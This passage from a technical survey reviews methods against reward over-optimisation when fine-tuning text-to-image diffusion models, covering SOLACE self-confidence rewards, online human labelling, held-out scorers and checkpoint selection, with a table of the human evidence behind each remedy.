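With γ = 1, a difference ten times as large has a hundred times the effect. The method then divides by the standard deviation over the whole batch to keep updates at a reasonable size. On FLUX, training with DanceGRPO on HPS-v2.1 and CLIP lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the new method gave 0.67. But on the long prompts of UniGenBench++, both methods scored below the untrained model's 69.2, with 65.7 for DanceGRPO and 68.3 for the new method. Sun and colleagues suspect that their training prompts were too short. Their rule also assumes that large differences in score reflect real differences in quality, which is false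 when a picture scores highly because of a serious flaw in the scorer.

### Using the generator's own predictions

It is possible to avoid an outside scorer altogether. Kim and Cho, in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, start from the observation that an image generator is better at removing noise from good pictures than from bad ones. Their method, SOLACE, generates a picture, adds known noise to it, and measures how accurately the model recovers that noise. At each noise level t, the reward is

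$$S_t=-\log(\text{mean squared error}),$$

apart from a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and the method averages this over several levels. An error of 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69, and an error of 0.1 gives 2.30. Every picture in a group gets the same eight noise samples, so none has an easier test than the others.

SOLACE alone raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and its text accuracy from 0.61 to 0.67, but hardly changed the human-preference scores. It is more interesting as a correction after training on another reward. Flow-GRPO training on PickScore had lowered GenEval from 0.65 to 0.54. SOLACE then raised it to 0.77 but lowered PickScore from 23.50 to 22.73, losing about two-thirds of the gain from the earlier training. Some of that gain may have been over-optimisation, but PickScore alone can't show how much.

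The model can exploit this reward as well. Added noise is very easy to recognise on a blank surface, and some runs collapsed into textureless pictures. Kim and Cho avoided this by training on only the last 60% of the denoising steps and using classifier-free guidance to generate the pictures. In a study of 40 people and about 3,600 responses, participants preferred SOLACE to the untrained model for both appearance and agreement with the prompt. The study didn't cover the correction of a model trained on PickScore, which was evaluated with automatic scores.

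### Collecting new human judgements during training

*HPSv3++* (2026), which extends Ma and colleagues' line of scorers, notes that the main diffusion methods, including DDPO, DPOK, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, keep the reward model frozen while the policy's outputs change. It calls for reward models that adapt during training.

The obvious way to keep the reward tied to human judgement is to show people the policy's latest outputs, add their choices to the preference data and retrain the reward model. If training has started to favour oversaturated pictures, people can reject them, and the next reward model can learn from examples missing from the original dataset. Ziegler and colleagues did this for text in 2019. D3PO also uses human choices between a generator's own pictures, but has no reward model. Neither study measures how much more new labels reduce over-optimisation in a modern image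 generator than the same number of labels collected in advance.

New labels can't correct faults that people like or don't notice, such as flattery or a loss of variety between pictures. D2-Align and GARDO address the loss of variety without new labels. D2-Align shifts the reward away from the style a scorer rates highest, and GARDO uses a diversity term.

### Testing whether a remedy works

Researchers can't detect a training reward's failure from the reward itself, so they normally check the outputs with scorers kept out of training. Zhu and colleagues used this check to show that DiffusionNFT's pictures got worse after training on text rendering. The check is weaker if the held-out scorer learned from data similar to the reward's or uses the same underlying network.

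To avoid misleading comparisons, *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compares methods only once they reach the same reward, such as 0.96 on text rendering, because a model that has learned less will usually have drifted less too. It also tries several KL strengths for the rival method, so that a poor setting doesn't put it at a disadvantage. It measures drift and diversity on 64 pictures per prompt, and excludes results from an image network closely related to one used in the reward.

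Human votes are the most direct test, but small studies can't detect small differences. With 400 independent votes, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The voters shouldn't know which method made which picture, and a test of variety should show them several pictures for each prompt. The remedies differ greatly in how far researchers have tested them with people:

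| Remedy | Human evidence | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in Flow-GRPO | None comparing runs with and without it | Automatic quality and preference scores |
| DDRL | Double-blind votes, about 10,000 evaluations | Reward scores |
| GARDO | None reported in the main comparisons | Held-out scorers, diversity |
| PG-OT | 10 annotators, 300 prompts | Seven automatic scorers |
| Pref-GRPO | None behind the headline gains | Gemini 2.5 Pro, automatic benchmarks |
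| Super-linear advantages | None reported in the main comparisons | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GenEval |
| SOLACE | 40 people, against the untrained model only | Automatic scores |
| D2-Align | Two studies with 20 evaluators each | Diversity measures |
| ArtifactReward | Human labels for choosing the question, none for the trained models | Model judges |

Developers can also use these measures to decide when to stop training, instead of choosing a checkpoint by eye as Black and colleagues did. A simple rule is to save the model regularly, score each version on held-out measures of quality and diversity, and stop when either starts to fall. A sudden rise in the KL divergence is another warning. It was large and unstable in the run by Zhu and colleagues that collapsed into plain text.

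A held-out scorer is no longer independent once a developer uses it to choose which checkpoint to keep. If the developer saves 50 checkpoints and picks the one with the highest ImageReward score, that score will be somewhat too high because of chance and the scorer's biases. The final test therefore needs different prompts and a different judge, preferably people who have not seen outputs from the earlier checkpoints.
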